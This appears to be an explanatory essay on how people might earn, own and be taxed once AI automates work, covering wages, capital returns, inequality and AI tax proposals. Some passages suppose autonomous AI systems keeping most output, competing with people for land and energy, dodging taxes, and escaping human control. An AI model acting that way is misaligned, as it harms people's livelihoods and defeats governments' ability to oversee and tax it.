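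Imas thinks performers are the wrong comparison, because care, teaching and hospitality employ far more people. Trammell replies that nursing and teaching have kept their share of spending mainly because no machine could do them. He also thinks that better machine-made alternatives could make people less willing to spend time on human services. For example, someone who prefers a driverless taxi would not ride with a human driver even for free.

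Both economists cite a study of American spending by Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on goods and services that take a lot of labour, as Imas would expect. But as the country got richer, labour's share of income fell, because new technology created more uses for capital. Imas accepts that labour's share may fall. He claims only that relational work will remain a substantial part of rich economies, and he worries more about poorer countries that rely on exporting commodities.

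### Whose income pays for human work?

The table assumed that people own all the machines. If AI systems hold some of the income themselves, as in case C, human wages depend on how much is left for people to spend. Total wages from human customers are:

W = s × H

H is all the income that people receive, and s is the share of it that they spend on human work. H includes the wages themselves, so it equals R + W, where R is income from assets and transfers. Substituting this into the equation gives:

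W = sR / (1 − s)

If people spend 20% of their income on human work, each dollar of income from assets or transfers supports 25 cents of wages. If that income (R) is zero, wages are zero too, however much people value each other's work. A barber and a tutor can pay each other, but each time one of them buys food or electricity, they have less money left to pay each other, and no outside income replaces it. Patel describes the same flow of money from the human economy to the machine economy.

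Suppose a country has a million people, half of whom work. Everyone spends 20% of their income on human work. AI systems receive the rest of the country's income and buy nothing from people.

| Total income | Share people receive | Income per person | Wage per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | 10% | $60,000 | $24,000 |
| $1.8 trillion | 1% | $18,000 | $7,200 |
| $6 trillion | 1% | $60,000 | $24,000 |

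When wages fall from 10% to 1% of the economy's total income, that total must grow tenfold to keep the average wage the same. If it only triples, the average wage falls to less than half the American poverty line of $15,650. The average person's income from all sources is still above that line, so they fail the wage test but pass the income test.

Even these figures may be too optimistic. If human services are a luxury, people will spend a smaller share of their income on them as they get poorer. If that share fell to 10% in the second row, the average wage would be only $3,600. Human incomes are the same in the last row as in the first, but AI systems have $5.94 trillion to spend instead of $540 billion, so they could bid up the price of the land and energy that people need.

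Reserving some jobs for humans by law would not remove this dependence. A government could require human judges and teachers, but it would still have to pay them out of taxes.

### Stars, savers and AI buyers

Average wages are also a poor guide to what most workers earn. Trammell notes that labour could keep a noticeable share of income only because a few top entertainers earn so much. If 100 stars received half the wages in the first row, everyone else would earn an average of about $12,000, which is below the poverty line. Money spent on care would spread across many more workers than money spent on famous performers, because a nurse can care for only a few patients at a time, while a singer can reach millions of people through recordings.

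Wealthy people may also save most of their income. Patel's example is Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, which uses its money to build data centres. That investment currently pays engineers and construction workers, but after full automation it might pay only for machines. Imas responds that the rich will spend more once extra machines earn lower returns, and that past tycoons used their fortunes to build libraries. Trammell thinks that people who never tire of accumulating capital will save the most and end up owning most of the wealth, especially if they live much longer.

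AI systems with incomes of their own might have no interest in human work. Imas sees no reason to expect a fully autonomous AI to prefer dealing with people. Patel suggests that competition would favour AI firms that invest in growth, so a firm that spent money on human baristas would fall behind one that bought more compute.

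## Could people live on what they own instead of what they earn?

People who sell their work to each other still need customers with some other source of income, such as property. Many retired people already live on dividends, interest and rent. After full automation (case B), anyone with enough shares could do the same, whatever happened to wages.

### How large a stake is enough?

A person who wants an investment to last forever can spend only what it earns each year. At a return of 5% after tax, wear and inflation, covering the American poverty line of $15,650 a year takes $313,000. At 50%, it takes $31,300. A 50% return would be extraordinary today but is conceivable in an economy where robot factories can build more robot factories. Even with less dramatic automation, the theory in *Uneven Growth* predicts higher returns to wealth and a greater chance of stagnant wages.

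If living costs rise, the owner must reinvest part of the return to keep up, and needs a larger stake:

S = C / (r − g)

S is the stake, C is the first year's living costs, r is the return and g is the yearly rise in living costs. The table applies the formula to the American poverty line and to the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, about $1,095 a year.

| Yearly return | Yearly rise in living costs | Stake for $15,650 a year | Stake for $1,095 a year |
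|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | $313,000 | $21,900 |
| 5% | 3% | $782,500 | $54,750 |
| 50% | 0% | $31,300 | $2,190 |
| 50% | 40% | $156,500 | $10,950 |
| 50% | 50% | No stake is enough | No stake is enough |

Land could make some living costs rise this fast. Suppose nearly all income comes from capital that returns 50% a year, and its owners reinvest four-fifths of what they earn. The economy then grows by 40% a year, and land rents could grow just as quickly. If land makes up a fifth of a person's living costs and other prices stay the same, the person needs about $56,000 in capital, including $31,300 for land. If the land's price reflected the same expected rents, they could instead buy it with the $31,300, which would protect them if rents rose even faster.

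Whether people could live on what they own depends on their return measured in the things they need, such as food. In Patel's interview, Trammell imagines a robot turning into 100 robots within a year, a return of almost 10,000% in robots. If the price of a robot falls by 99% relative to food over the same year, the owner can buy no more food than before.

### Who owns what

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, if everyone has the same amount, to 1, if one person has everything. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, December 2025) gives American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and 42% held no shares in 2022. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which would add little to an automated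 economy.

World figures are similar. The table combines Trammell's figures for American shareholdings with world figures from *World Inequality Report 2026*, the People's Archive of Rural India's summary of research by the World Inequality Lab. The first two columns rank people by wealth and the last by income.

| Group | Public shares held by American households | World wealth | World income |
|---|---|---|---|
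| Richest tenth | 93% | 75% | 53% |
| Next 40% | 6% | 23% | 39% |
| Poorest half | 1% | 2% | 8% |

If all American income came from shares and ownership stayed as it is, the poorest half would receive 1% of the total, making their average income 2% of the national average. For that to reach the poverty line, national income per person would have to be about $780,000, more than eight times today's GDP per person. At the 18% growth rate in Korinek and Suh's simulations, this would take about 13 years. Even with ownership this unequal, fast growth could therefore give the average person in the poorest half enough to live on, if something supported them in the meantime. But many people in that half own no shares, and they would have no income however much the economy grew.

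According to Bloomberg Government's *World’s Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025), a person in the poorest half of the world's population owns $7,550 on average. At a 5% annual return, this would earn $378 a year, about a third of the extreme poverty line. At 50%, it would earn $3,775, more than three times the line. But much of this wealth is probably houses, small plots and livestock, which would not earn 50% just because robot factories did.

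### Why saving by the rich used to raise wages

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow for generations because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers.

One example is a desert where a few people own all the oases. An owner who digs another oasis earns more, but also lowers the price of water a little. If all the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price falls so far that their combined income drops, and everyone else gets cheap water.

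The same can happen to capital as a whole. Suppose output is Y = 2KL / (K + L), which gives capital (K) and labour (L) an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. With one unit of each, owners and workers each receive 0.5. If owners accumulate four units of capital, their total income falls to 0.32 and wages rise to 1.28. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, so that Y = K + L, the same saving raises the owners' income from 1 to 4 and leaves wages at 1. Saving by the rich then increases inequality instead of reducing it.

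The evidence that the correction worked in the past is fairly strong. Trammell cites a finding, from a review of 2,419 estimates in 77 studies, that capital is not a close substitute for labour in the United States. Rognlie (2016) showed that the long-term rise in capital's share of income, which Piketty had pointed to, came entirely from housing in large developed countries, after subtracting depreciation.

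### Why the most patient would pull ahead

Once wages no longer rise with the capital stock, differences in saving matter much more. Suppose two heirs have $1 million each, and one reinvests 90% of the return while the other reinvests half. At a return of 5%, the first heir is about 1.5 times as rich as the second after 20 years. At a return of 50%, the first is about 19 times as rich.

The second heir has fallen far behind but is not poor. Their fortune has grown to about $87 million, and they can spend more than $20 million a year. Most of Trammell's argument is about this kind of relative decline.

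Falling behind becomes dangerous if the richest savers also push up the cost of living. Suppose the second heir's living costs start at $15,650 and rise by 40% a year. After 31 years, they exceed the heir's income. This is an extreme case, because it treats all living costs as land rents, and the heir could start saving more. But it shows why a growing fortune is not always enough to pass the income test.

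The rich may also earn higher returns. *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (Bond and Kremens, 2024) cites estimates that their risk-adjusted returns are 1 to 3 percentage points higher than those of ordinary savers. Fortune (2026) reports that the combined wealth of one group of wealthier millionaires has grown by 8.7% a year since 2000, compared with 4% for less wealthy millionaires. This is weaker evidence, because some of the wealthier group's growth probably came from people who became rich enough to join it.

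In the past, fortunes also shrank when heirs squandered them, and people built new ones from wages and business ideas. Trammell expects both to become rarer. Families could use trusts to stop heirs from spending the capital. Someone who lost everything could not earn it back by working. Young people could not save from wages, so a child whose parents left nothing would need a gift or a transfer to get started.

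### Can small savers buy in?

Small savers can keep up only if they can buy the assets that grow fastest. According to Trammell, private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. One reason for the increase is that more of a company's value lies in technology that outsiders find hard to assess. A large investor can pay experts to examine a start-up, but somebody with $1,000 to invest cannot. If wealth becomes very concentrated, companies will also have less reason to go public, because small savers will have little money to invest.

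Trammell was more optimistic in Patel's June 2026 interview. He pointed out that public markets still account for more than 80% of the value of American companies that aren't tiny, and he expected AI to make it cheaper to go public. He also guessed that OpenAI and Anthropic would go public soon.

Anthropic went public in November. Rogers (2026), in *Anthropic makes mega $81B IPO*, reports that it raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the largest public offering ever. In October, it had considered reserving up to 20% of the offering for individuals, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, expects index funds to bring the shares into many Americans' 401(k) plans, retirement accounts that people pay into through their employers. But the shares began trading at $111.50, so anyone who had to wait for trading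 to open paid 34% more than investors in the offering. Earlier private investors had presumably gained much more.

The Labor Department has also proposed a rule that would make it easier for 401(k) plans to consider private investments (Antonelli, 2026, *Should you fear private market assets in your 401(k)?*). Both changes help people who already have savings. But 401(k) contributions come out of wages, so people without an account when wages collapse will find it hard to start one.

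### Why poor countries might stop catching up

Over the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. The poorest countries had plenty of workers and little equipment, so each new machine added a lot to output. Suppose two countries produce output Y = 2KL / (K + L) from capital K and labor L. If one has four units of capital per worker and the other has one, an extra unit of capital earns about six times as much in the poorer country, which gives investors a good reason to build there.

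If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, an extra unit of capital earns the same in a country with many workers as in one with few, so having many workers no longer attracts investment. Trammell writes that, to a first approximation, each country's income per person would then stay proportional to the capital it started with. Countries with valuable resources could still attract investment, as the Gulf states attract data centres with their oil, but foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

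The end of catch-up growth would not by itself make anyone poorer. A country with a tenth as much capital per person as a rich country could keep earning a tenth as much per person while both grew quickly. The more immediate danger is that rich countries automate the production of goods they now import, so poor countries lose their export earnings before they own many assets that benefit from AI.

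Trammell advises poor countries to start buying shares in the global economy now, through national funds or subsidies for their citizens' savings. He argues in Patel's interview that if capital becomes productive enough to replace most work, "a little bit of savings will save a lot of people". This fits the figures for 50% returns, as long as the savings are in the right assets and grow much faster than food prices. Patel doubts that owning an index of large American companies would be enough, because a few private firms might capture most of the gains. Alex Imas thinks an index could be enough if AI spreads like electricity and mainly benefits the companies that use it.

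### Would capital take everything?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income, but doubts it would approach 100%. People save only if they expect a return that makes up for waiting and for their machines' loss of value. He puts the reward for waiting at 3–5% a year. Rapid progress also makes machines obsolete sooner, and AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year. For people to keep accumulating capital, it would then have to keep earning about 33% a year before depreciation, however much of it they had built. If returns fell below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

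Obsolescence also matters to small savers. If machines earn 50% a year but lose 30% of their value each year, the owner's return is 20%, and the investment needed for an income at the American poverty line rises from $31,300 to $78,250.

But the 33% hurdle is probably too high for the economy as a whole, because many kinds of capital last much longer than AI chips. Bond and Kremens add 2% for impatience to average depreciation of 4.32%, which gives a hurdle of 6.3%. They estimate that capital earns at least 11.1% before depreciation.

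Their model also has a different route to a labour share of zero, in which tasks remain complements but automation keeps taking over more of them. Capital's share approaches 100% if:

θ > (1 − σ)(A − δ − ρ)

Here θ is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that firms automate each year, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. A is what a unit of capital produces once capital can do every task, δ is depreciation and ρ is impatience. With σ at 0.5, firms would have to automate at least 2.4% of the remaining tasks each year. Bond and Kremens estimate the actual rate at 0.9%. Their estimate uses data from 1970 to 2019, so it is weak evidence of how fast AI could automate work now.

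Even above the threshold, workers in this model do not become destitute, because they save part of their wages and buy capital, though they earn lower returns than the owners. With Bond and Kremens's figures, the owners' spending would grow by about 2.4% a year and the workers' by between 0.9% and 1.9%. Workers would fall further behind the owners, and would get richer only because they start saving before wages become a negligible part of the economy.

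Albrecht also says that workers do not starve in his own model. But that model has only capital and labour, so whatever income capital does not receive goes to workers. He mentions that land could stop accumulation before capital receives all income. In that case, much of the remaining income would go to landowners, and workers would face higher rents.

Trammell added a note to his essay the day after Albrecht's criticism appeared. Without mentioning Albrecht, he clarified that people might still work after full automation, possibly for very high wages. This removes some of the disagreement about destitution, but not the disagreement about whether capital could keep accumulating. Inequality could also become extreme well before capital's share of income reached 100%. If capital owners received 80% of income and stock ownership stayed as concentrated as it is in the United States, the richest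 tenth would receive about three-quarters of all income from stock alone.

### What happened to landed wealth

Trammell expects the richest and most patient investors, or their heirs, to end up with nearly everything. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge argues that old fortunes might instead shrink to a tiny fraction of the economy. His example is the landed aristocracy, which owned most capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats were well placed to finance factories and railways, but industrialists overtook them within 100 to 200 years.

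Millidge gives several reasons. The best investments were new kinds of capital, which landowners understood less well than farms. Many industrialists started with a small loan and used their profits to expand, so outsiders had little chance to buy in. Landowners also couldn't charge an industrialist for the full value of a factory site without knowing what the factory would earn. He expects AI systems to have the same advantages over human investors. If AI systems can own property, they could build up and compound their own capital.

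Even if the original owners lose only a little of their share in each round of growth, the losses add up. If 1% of their share passes to newcomers each round, the original owners hold half of the economy after about 69 rounds. If half passes to newcomers each round, the original owners hold less than 1% after seven. But their wealth can still grow. In an economy that doubles each round, owners who lose 1% of their share end the round with 1.98 times as much wealth as before, and owners who lose half end it with the same amount. Millidge thinks almost everyone might live far better than today while humanity's share of the economy shrinks towards zero.

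How well the experience of aristocrats applies to modern investors depends partly on what people own. Aristocrats held mostly land, and steam power made land less important to production. Someone who owns shares in thousands of companies is less exposed to this kind of change, but someone whose only asset is a house in a small town also depends on a single kind of asset, and doesn't collect rent from it as aristocrats did.

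Old families declined partly because they failed to diversify, but also because heirs spent their inheritances and gave money to foundations. Patel suggests that the Rockefellers' heirs might be trillionaires if they had been able to buy an index of the whole economy. But because of the spending and giving, the decline of old fortunes does not show how much wealth passed to newcomers through investment alone. Index funds also solve only part of the problem, because they usually buy companies after much of their early growth.

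The comparison also depends on who owns the newcomers. Industrialists were people, and they kept much of what they built. Trammell expects this source of new fortunes to disappear once the entrepreneurs are AI systems that people own and leave to their heirs. If AI systems instead keep their profits, as in case C, Millidge's argument applies and the human share can shrink. A smaller share might not hurt people who own far more than they need. But if the cost of land and energy rises as fast as the economy, someone who starts with twice their upkeep would fall below it after about 70 rounds, even with a leak of only 1% per round.

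## What could governments tax once wages shrink?

People who own too little to live on would need transfers, and governments now pay for transfers largely by taxing wages. About three quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). Payroll taxes bring in about 36% of the total and individual income taxes about 49%, and only a fifth of the income tax comes from business and investment income.

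The table gives a broader measure that includes state and local taxes. The figures are for 2023 and come from *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) by the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries.

| Source of tax revenue | United States | OECD average |
|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 40.0% | 23.7% |
| Social security contributions | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| Taxes on goods and services | 16.6% | 31.3% |
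| Corporate income tax | 8.6% | 11.9% |
| Property taxes | 11.3% | 5.1% |

The first two rows add up to 63.5% for the United States and 49.2% for the OECD. Both totals overstate what wages contribute, because people also pay income tax on dividends and pensions. But the OECD (2025) found that wages were the main source of personal income tax in all 29 countries that supplied figures, though the wage share had fallen in most since 2011.

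Most OECD countries tax capital more lightly than labour. When a firm replaces a worker with AI and the wage becomes profit, tax revenue can therefore fall even if output rises. If the profit goes to a foreign AI company, the worker's government may collect nothing. In *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, Ieong, Saputra and colleagues simulate six scenarios for an average OECD country. Over ten years, total revenue ranges from roughly flat to 15% lower, and the loss reaches 28% when the cost of supporting displaced workers is included.

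The technology think tank ITIF considers such fears exaggerated. In its model, described in *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation*, labour starts with 57% of income, and revenue falls from one year to the next only if that share drops to 52% in a single year. For the tax base to keep eroding for ten years, labour's share would have to fall to about 21%, which ITIF regards as too extreme to plan for. That judgement is reasonable under partial automation (case A), but under full automation the share could fall even lower. ITIF also assumes that most of the gains stay in the country, which is more likely in the United States than in countries that import their AI.

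### The most a wage tax can raise

Could governments make up the difference by taxing the remaining wages more heavily? Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages could bring in:

R/Y = s / (1 + εs)

R is revenue, Y is output and s is labour's share of income. The elasticity ε measures how much people cut their hours when tax reduces their take-home pay. The tax rate that raises the most revenue is 1 / (1 + εs). The table applies these formulas with ε = 0.5.

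| Labour share | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 40% | 83% | 33% |
| 20% | 91% | 18% |
| 5% | 98% | 5% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 1% |

The best tax rate on wages approaches 100% because output hardly depends on how much people work, so the government loses little when they stop. But the wages it can tax keep shrinking. American governments collect taxes worth 25.6% of GDP. Once labour's share fell to 20%, even a 91% tax on wages would raise less than that.

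A smaller share of output can still be a lot of money. If output grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 60% to 5%, the most a wage tax could raise would fall by only a sixth. That might cover food and medicine if AI made them cheap. It would not keep up with anything whose cost rose as fast as output, as land rents might.

### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes while people own the machines and consume what they produce (case B). A consumption tax in effect taxes both wages and existing wealth. Suppose a government introduces a permanent 25% sales tax on everything. Someone who earns and spends $50,000 gets $40,000 worth of goods and pays $10,000 in tax, as if the government had taken 20% of the wage. Someone with $500,000 in savings can buy $400,000 worth of goods, as if the government had taken 20% of the savings on the day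 the tax began. A constant consumption tax at rate t has the same effect as taxing all wages, and existing wealth once, at a rate of t / (1 + t).

The owner of the savings gains nothing by delaying spending. If the $500,000 doubles before they spend it, they can buy $800,000 worth of goods, which is still 20% less than without the tax. But a tax on the yearly return builds up over time. With returns of 5%, a 50% tax on them reduces what savings can buy after ten years by 21%. With returns of 50%, the reduction is 84%, which would give people good reason to spend their money now instead of investing it.

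Korinek and Lockwood prove that, in their model, a government can replace any tax on the normal return to capital with a higher consumption tax and leave everyone at least as well off. The normal return is the minimum return investors need to invest. The proof assumes that people can borrow freely and that differences in their earning ability do not change over time.

Today, high consumption taxes discourage work because they reduce what a wage can buy. In an economy where nobody needs to work, that would no longer matter. Suppose one person owns all the capital, another owns nothing, and together they consume 100 units of goods a year. The government taxes consumption and splits the money equally between them. The person without capital gets 25 units with a 100% tax, 40 with a 400% tax, and 45 with a 900% tax. In theory, the government could bring the two as close to equality as it liked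 without discouraging investment.

In practice, people would evade a tax of 900%, or barter, or make more things at home. Korinek and Lockwood find that if such problems limit consumption taxes, some tax on capital income becomes worthwhile even though it slows growth. A uniform consumption tax also makes a dishwasher more expensive but leaves washing by hand untaxed, which encourages people to waste time on chores. To reduce this bias, Korinek and Lockwood suggest heavier taxes on goods that go with time-consuming activities. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), which comments on an earlier draft, Matthew Weinzierl doubts that such refinements would be worth the trouble in a very rich economy.

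He also thinks the shift would be less radical than the two economists suggest. Most rich countries already have a value-added tax, and American tax breaks for retirement saving make the income tax resemble a tax on spending. The economists accept much of this in the final version of their paper.

Saving could be a bigger obstacle. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace all American taxes, because people consume about two thirds of income. If owners reinvested four fifths of their income to take advantage of high returns, the rate would have to be 125% to raise the same share of income. The owners would pay more tax when they eventually spent their fortunes, but people without wages would need support before then, so the government would have to borrow against that future revenue or own capital itself.

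A consumption tax also leaves ownership as concentrated as before. Trammell and Patel agree that a flat tax on consumption, with equal payments to everyone, would not discourage saving. They still want a steeply progressive tax on capital, because they fear a few owners would otherwise hold most of the political power. They admit this tax would slow growth more than capital taxes do today, since saving would be the main source of growth. Heavier taxes on large inheritances might discourage saving less, because about half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived longer.

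### Chips, robots and tokens

Many proposals would tax AI directly. Korinek and Lockwood care most about whether the tax falls on machines that produce things or on what people consume.

| Tax | What it falls on | When Korinek and Lockwood would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | Chips and data centres | Mainly in case C |
| Robot tax | Owning or operating robots | Mainly in case C |
| Token tax | AI-generated text, images and video | Case B, for final users only |
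| Robot services tax | Services such as cleaning by robots | Case B |
| Digital services tax | Subscriptions and other consumer services | Case B |

Suppose a warehouse can buy a robot for $100,000 that saves it $12,000 a year after wear. Investors require a return of $10,000 a year on that amount, so the warehouse buys it. If the government charges $3,000 a year for each robot, the saving falls to $9,000, so the warehouse doesn't buy it. The government collects nothing, and the economy loses $2,000 a year. A sales tax on what customers order raises money without affecting this choice, because customers pay the same rate whether a robot or a person packs the order.

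A tax on tokens can have the same problem as a robot tax. If a farm, a mill and a bakery all use AI, each pays the tax and passes it on, so the price of bread includes it three times. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore exempt businesses, much as businesses get back the value-added tax they pay on supplies. They compare a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Korinek is an unpaid member of an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.

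ITIF objects that large technology companies could absorb a token or compute tax more easily than small firms, which have been slower to adopt AI. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues that AI supports so many other inventions that slowing it would cost far more than it saved, and that nobody knows enough about a future without work to rewrite the tax code for it. Defining what to tax is also a problem, and in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks what counts as one robot or one token. Even with a clear definition, a fixed charge per token would take up a larger share of the price as tokens got cheaper, so a tax set as a percentage of the price would be more stable.

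These objections are strongest against taxes on machines in general and weaker where the tax code already favours machines. Korinek and Lockwood note that when firms can deduct both interest and accelerated depreciation, the tax on a debt-financed investment can be negative, which amounts to a subsidy. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. A small tax on AI might only cancel part of such an advantage, although removing the tax breaks would be more direct.

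A robot tax could also help workers by encouraging companies to invent tools for people instead of replacements for them. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz make this case for economies where redistribution is costly. The benefit disappears once labour has lost most of its value, because workers then have little wage income left to protect.

### Proposals in the United States

On 7 August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and two other House Democrats introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. It would tax large AI companies on the tokens they sell or on their AI revenue, whichever raises more (Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). The money would create jobs in areas such as construction and care. The rates would be 2% of the value of tokens and 3% of revenue while unemployment was 5% or less, and would rise with unemployment above that level (Osmonbekov,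 *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026).

The bill does not follow Korinek and Lockwood's advice to exempt production. A company that runs an open-weight model, which anybody can download, would pay the tax if it used the model to cut its workforce costs. But a low tax does little harm, because the harm from a tax tends to grow with the square of its rate. A 3% tax does about a hundredth of the harm of a 30% tax. It also raises little money. If AI companies' sales reached a tenth of GDP, a 3% tax on them would raise 0.3% of GDP.

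Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, which would go into a public fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). The tax resembles the levy on existing wealth that is part of a consumption tax. In theory, such a levy does not discourage investment if nobody expects it and everybody believes it won't be repeated. Korinek and Lockwood consider it impractical because investors would have trouble believing it was a one-time levy.

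Other senators have proposed taxing data centres. Elizabeth Warren called for an excise tax on the energy they use, and Ron Wyden proposed an excise tax and changes to how the tax code treats data centres. Republicans are more cautious, though not all are opposed. In Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), Senator Mike Rounds warns that if the United States taxes AI, "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere", while Senator Josh Hawley describes the push for such taxes as "not bad". The article reports that AI bills in Congress had little momentum in June.

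### When AI systems keep the output

Consumption taxes would raise little if AI systems used most of the output for their own purposes (case C). Suppose an AI company earns $100 billion, spends $95 billion on chips, power plants and projects of its own, and pays $5 billion to people, who spend it all. A 37.5% consumption tax would collect less than $2 billion. Revenue could also be low without autonomous AI if a few owners already had everything they wanted and reinvested the rest of their income.

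Governments could also tax what an AI consumes, if they could identify it. This might be difficult, because a tax office might have no way of knowing whether a giant telescope is a research investment or something the AI simply wants. Korinek and Lockwood therefore consider taxing the AI's capital directly. They treat the AI like a growing tree, which will yield less later if people harvest too much now.

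In this model, one AI owns all the capital, K. Each unit of capital becomes A units by the end of the year, including what remains of the original unit. The AI first spends some of this on its own goals, and the government cannot tax that part. The government takes a fraction τ of the rest, and people have only this tax revenue to live on. The AI reinvests what is left.

Both the AI and the people value a given percentage increase in their spending equally, however rich they are. The AI values next year at γ times this year, and people value it at β times this year, where both numbers are below 1. The AI then always spends a fraction 1 − γ of output on its own goals, whatever the tax rate. This gives:

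People's consumption = τγAK

Next year's capital = (1 − τ)γAK

A higher tax raises consumption by the same percentage in every year, but it also slows growth, and the loss builds up over time. Leaving out terms that do not depend on the tax, people's total welfare is:

ln(τ) / (1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)²

The tax rate that maximises this is τ = 1 − β. If people value next year 4% less than this year, β is 0.96 and the best rate is 4%. The rate doesn't depend on how productive the AI is or how much it discounts the future.

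The table shows how this works if capital starts at 1,000 and would grow by 20% a year without the tax.

| Tax rate | Revenue in first year | Revenue after 10 years | Revenue after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 48 | 198 | 3,348 |
| 11% | 132 | 255 | 950 |
| 20% | 240 | 160 | 71 |

The 4% tax applies to the AI's capital as well as its return, so it takes much more than a 4% income tax would. Capital would have grown by 200 in the first year, and the tax takes 48 of that, or 24%. Existing corporate taxes would be a poor substitute, because an AI company that kept reinvesting could deduct depreciation and interest and might report little taxable profit.

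The result depends heavily on how people weigh the present against the future. If they are less willing to give up consumption now for more later, Korinek and Lockwood calculate a best rate of about 11% for the economy in the table. If capital would grow by 50% a year, their formula gives 20%, because people have less reason to postpone consumption the richer they expect to become.

The model also doesn't include a minimum that people need to survive. If they needed 100 units a year, the 4% tax would leave them short for more than five years, so a government would have to tax more at first. But revenue from a constant tax rate grows as fast as the AI's capital, so transfers could keep up even if land rents rose as fast as the economy.

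Another questionable assumption is that the AI never changes its behaviour to avoid the tax. A real AI might shift resources from taxed investments to projects the government cannot tax. The government would then collect less, and the best tax rate might be different.

Weinzierl worries less about taxing capital if people still control the AI, because slower growth would matter less in a world of abundance and taxing the owners might make the public more willing to accept the system. If people don't control the AI, he asks why it would "allow" them to tax it. Korinek and Lockwood's answer applies only while governments can still enforce the law.

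### Why capital could escape

The harvesting model has only one government, so capital can't move elsewhere. With several countries, an investor can respond to a tax by building in another country. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment in the other. Once the investor's total capital has grown by half, the country with the lower tax has twice as much of it as the other. If capital earns 5% a year and the investor reinvests everything, this takes about eight years. At 50% it takes one year, and at 100% about seven months.

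Capital that wears out quickly can move even sooner, because investors can replace it in another country. For example, an investor might own equal amounts of chips in two countries, with the chips losing 30% of their value each year. If the investor put all replacements and returns into the country with the lower tax, that country would have twice as much of the capital as the other after one year, even if the return after depreciation were just 5%.

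Full automation would also remove one of the main reasons to stay, which is the need to be near skilled workers. A robot factory could operate almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or in space. It would still need electricity and materials, so the move might be slower than these figures indicate.

Taxes on final consumption are less vulnerable to relocation than taxes on data centres, because customers can pay them at home wherever the data centre is. This strengthens the case for consumption taxes while people still do most of the consuming. In Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, economists at the Tax Foundation warn that Wyden's proposal and a similar one by Senator Mark Warner could drive data centres overseas. They would rather tax the resulting profits. But companies can also move profits between countries on paper, and an autonomous AI that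 reinvested everything might not report any.

If every country charged the same tax, capital would have no low-tax country to move to. But each country would be tempted to undercut the others, and Trammell and Patel think full automation would strengthen the temptation. Today's tax havens have small populations, so their real economies stay small and larger countries can pressure them. In 2010, the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy.

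A haven whose economy ran on machines could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Suppose it starts with 1% of the world's capital, and its capital grows by 50% a year while the rest of the world's grows by 20%. After about 21 years it would have more capital than all other countries combined, and it might by then be strong enough to threaten them. An agreement would therefore be easier to reach before any country had pulled far ahead. Trammell and Patel hope that AI could help by detecting cheating and making threats of punishment more believable, but they call this hope tenuous.

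### Land stays where it is

Land cannot move abroad, and taxing it does not reduce the amount of it. In the earlier example, an AI firm would pay 20 sacks of grain a year for an acre. If the government takes 12 sacks in tax, the owner still has 8, and the firm still uses the acre. The 12 sacks can feed two people who need 6 each. But if the tax rises above 20 sacks, nobody will want to own the acre, because the tax will exceed the rent.

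For a whole country, too, taxes on land and other natural resources cannot raise more than those resources earn. Excluding urban land, they now earn about 5% of income, which is less than a sixth of what OECD governments collect in tax. Including urban land raises the limit, but that land could lose some of its value if capital moved away.

A land tax could raise more if machines competed with people for land and made it scarcer. If landowners' share of income reached 30%, taxing most of that share would raise nearly as much as American governments collect from all taxes today. If wages collapsed while land stayed cheap, a land tax would raise much less, and governments would have to rely on taxing consumption or capital.

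Korinek and Lockwood would extend the same principle to radio spectrum, satellite orbits, some mineral deposits and datasets that nobody can replicate. They would also tax monopoly profits, which could be large if a few companies dominate AI. These gains are hard to tell apart from rewards for work and risk. Part of a field's rent may pay for its irrigation, exploration can turn up more minerals, and the prospect of a huge profit may have persuaded investors to fund a company that seemed likely to fail.

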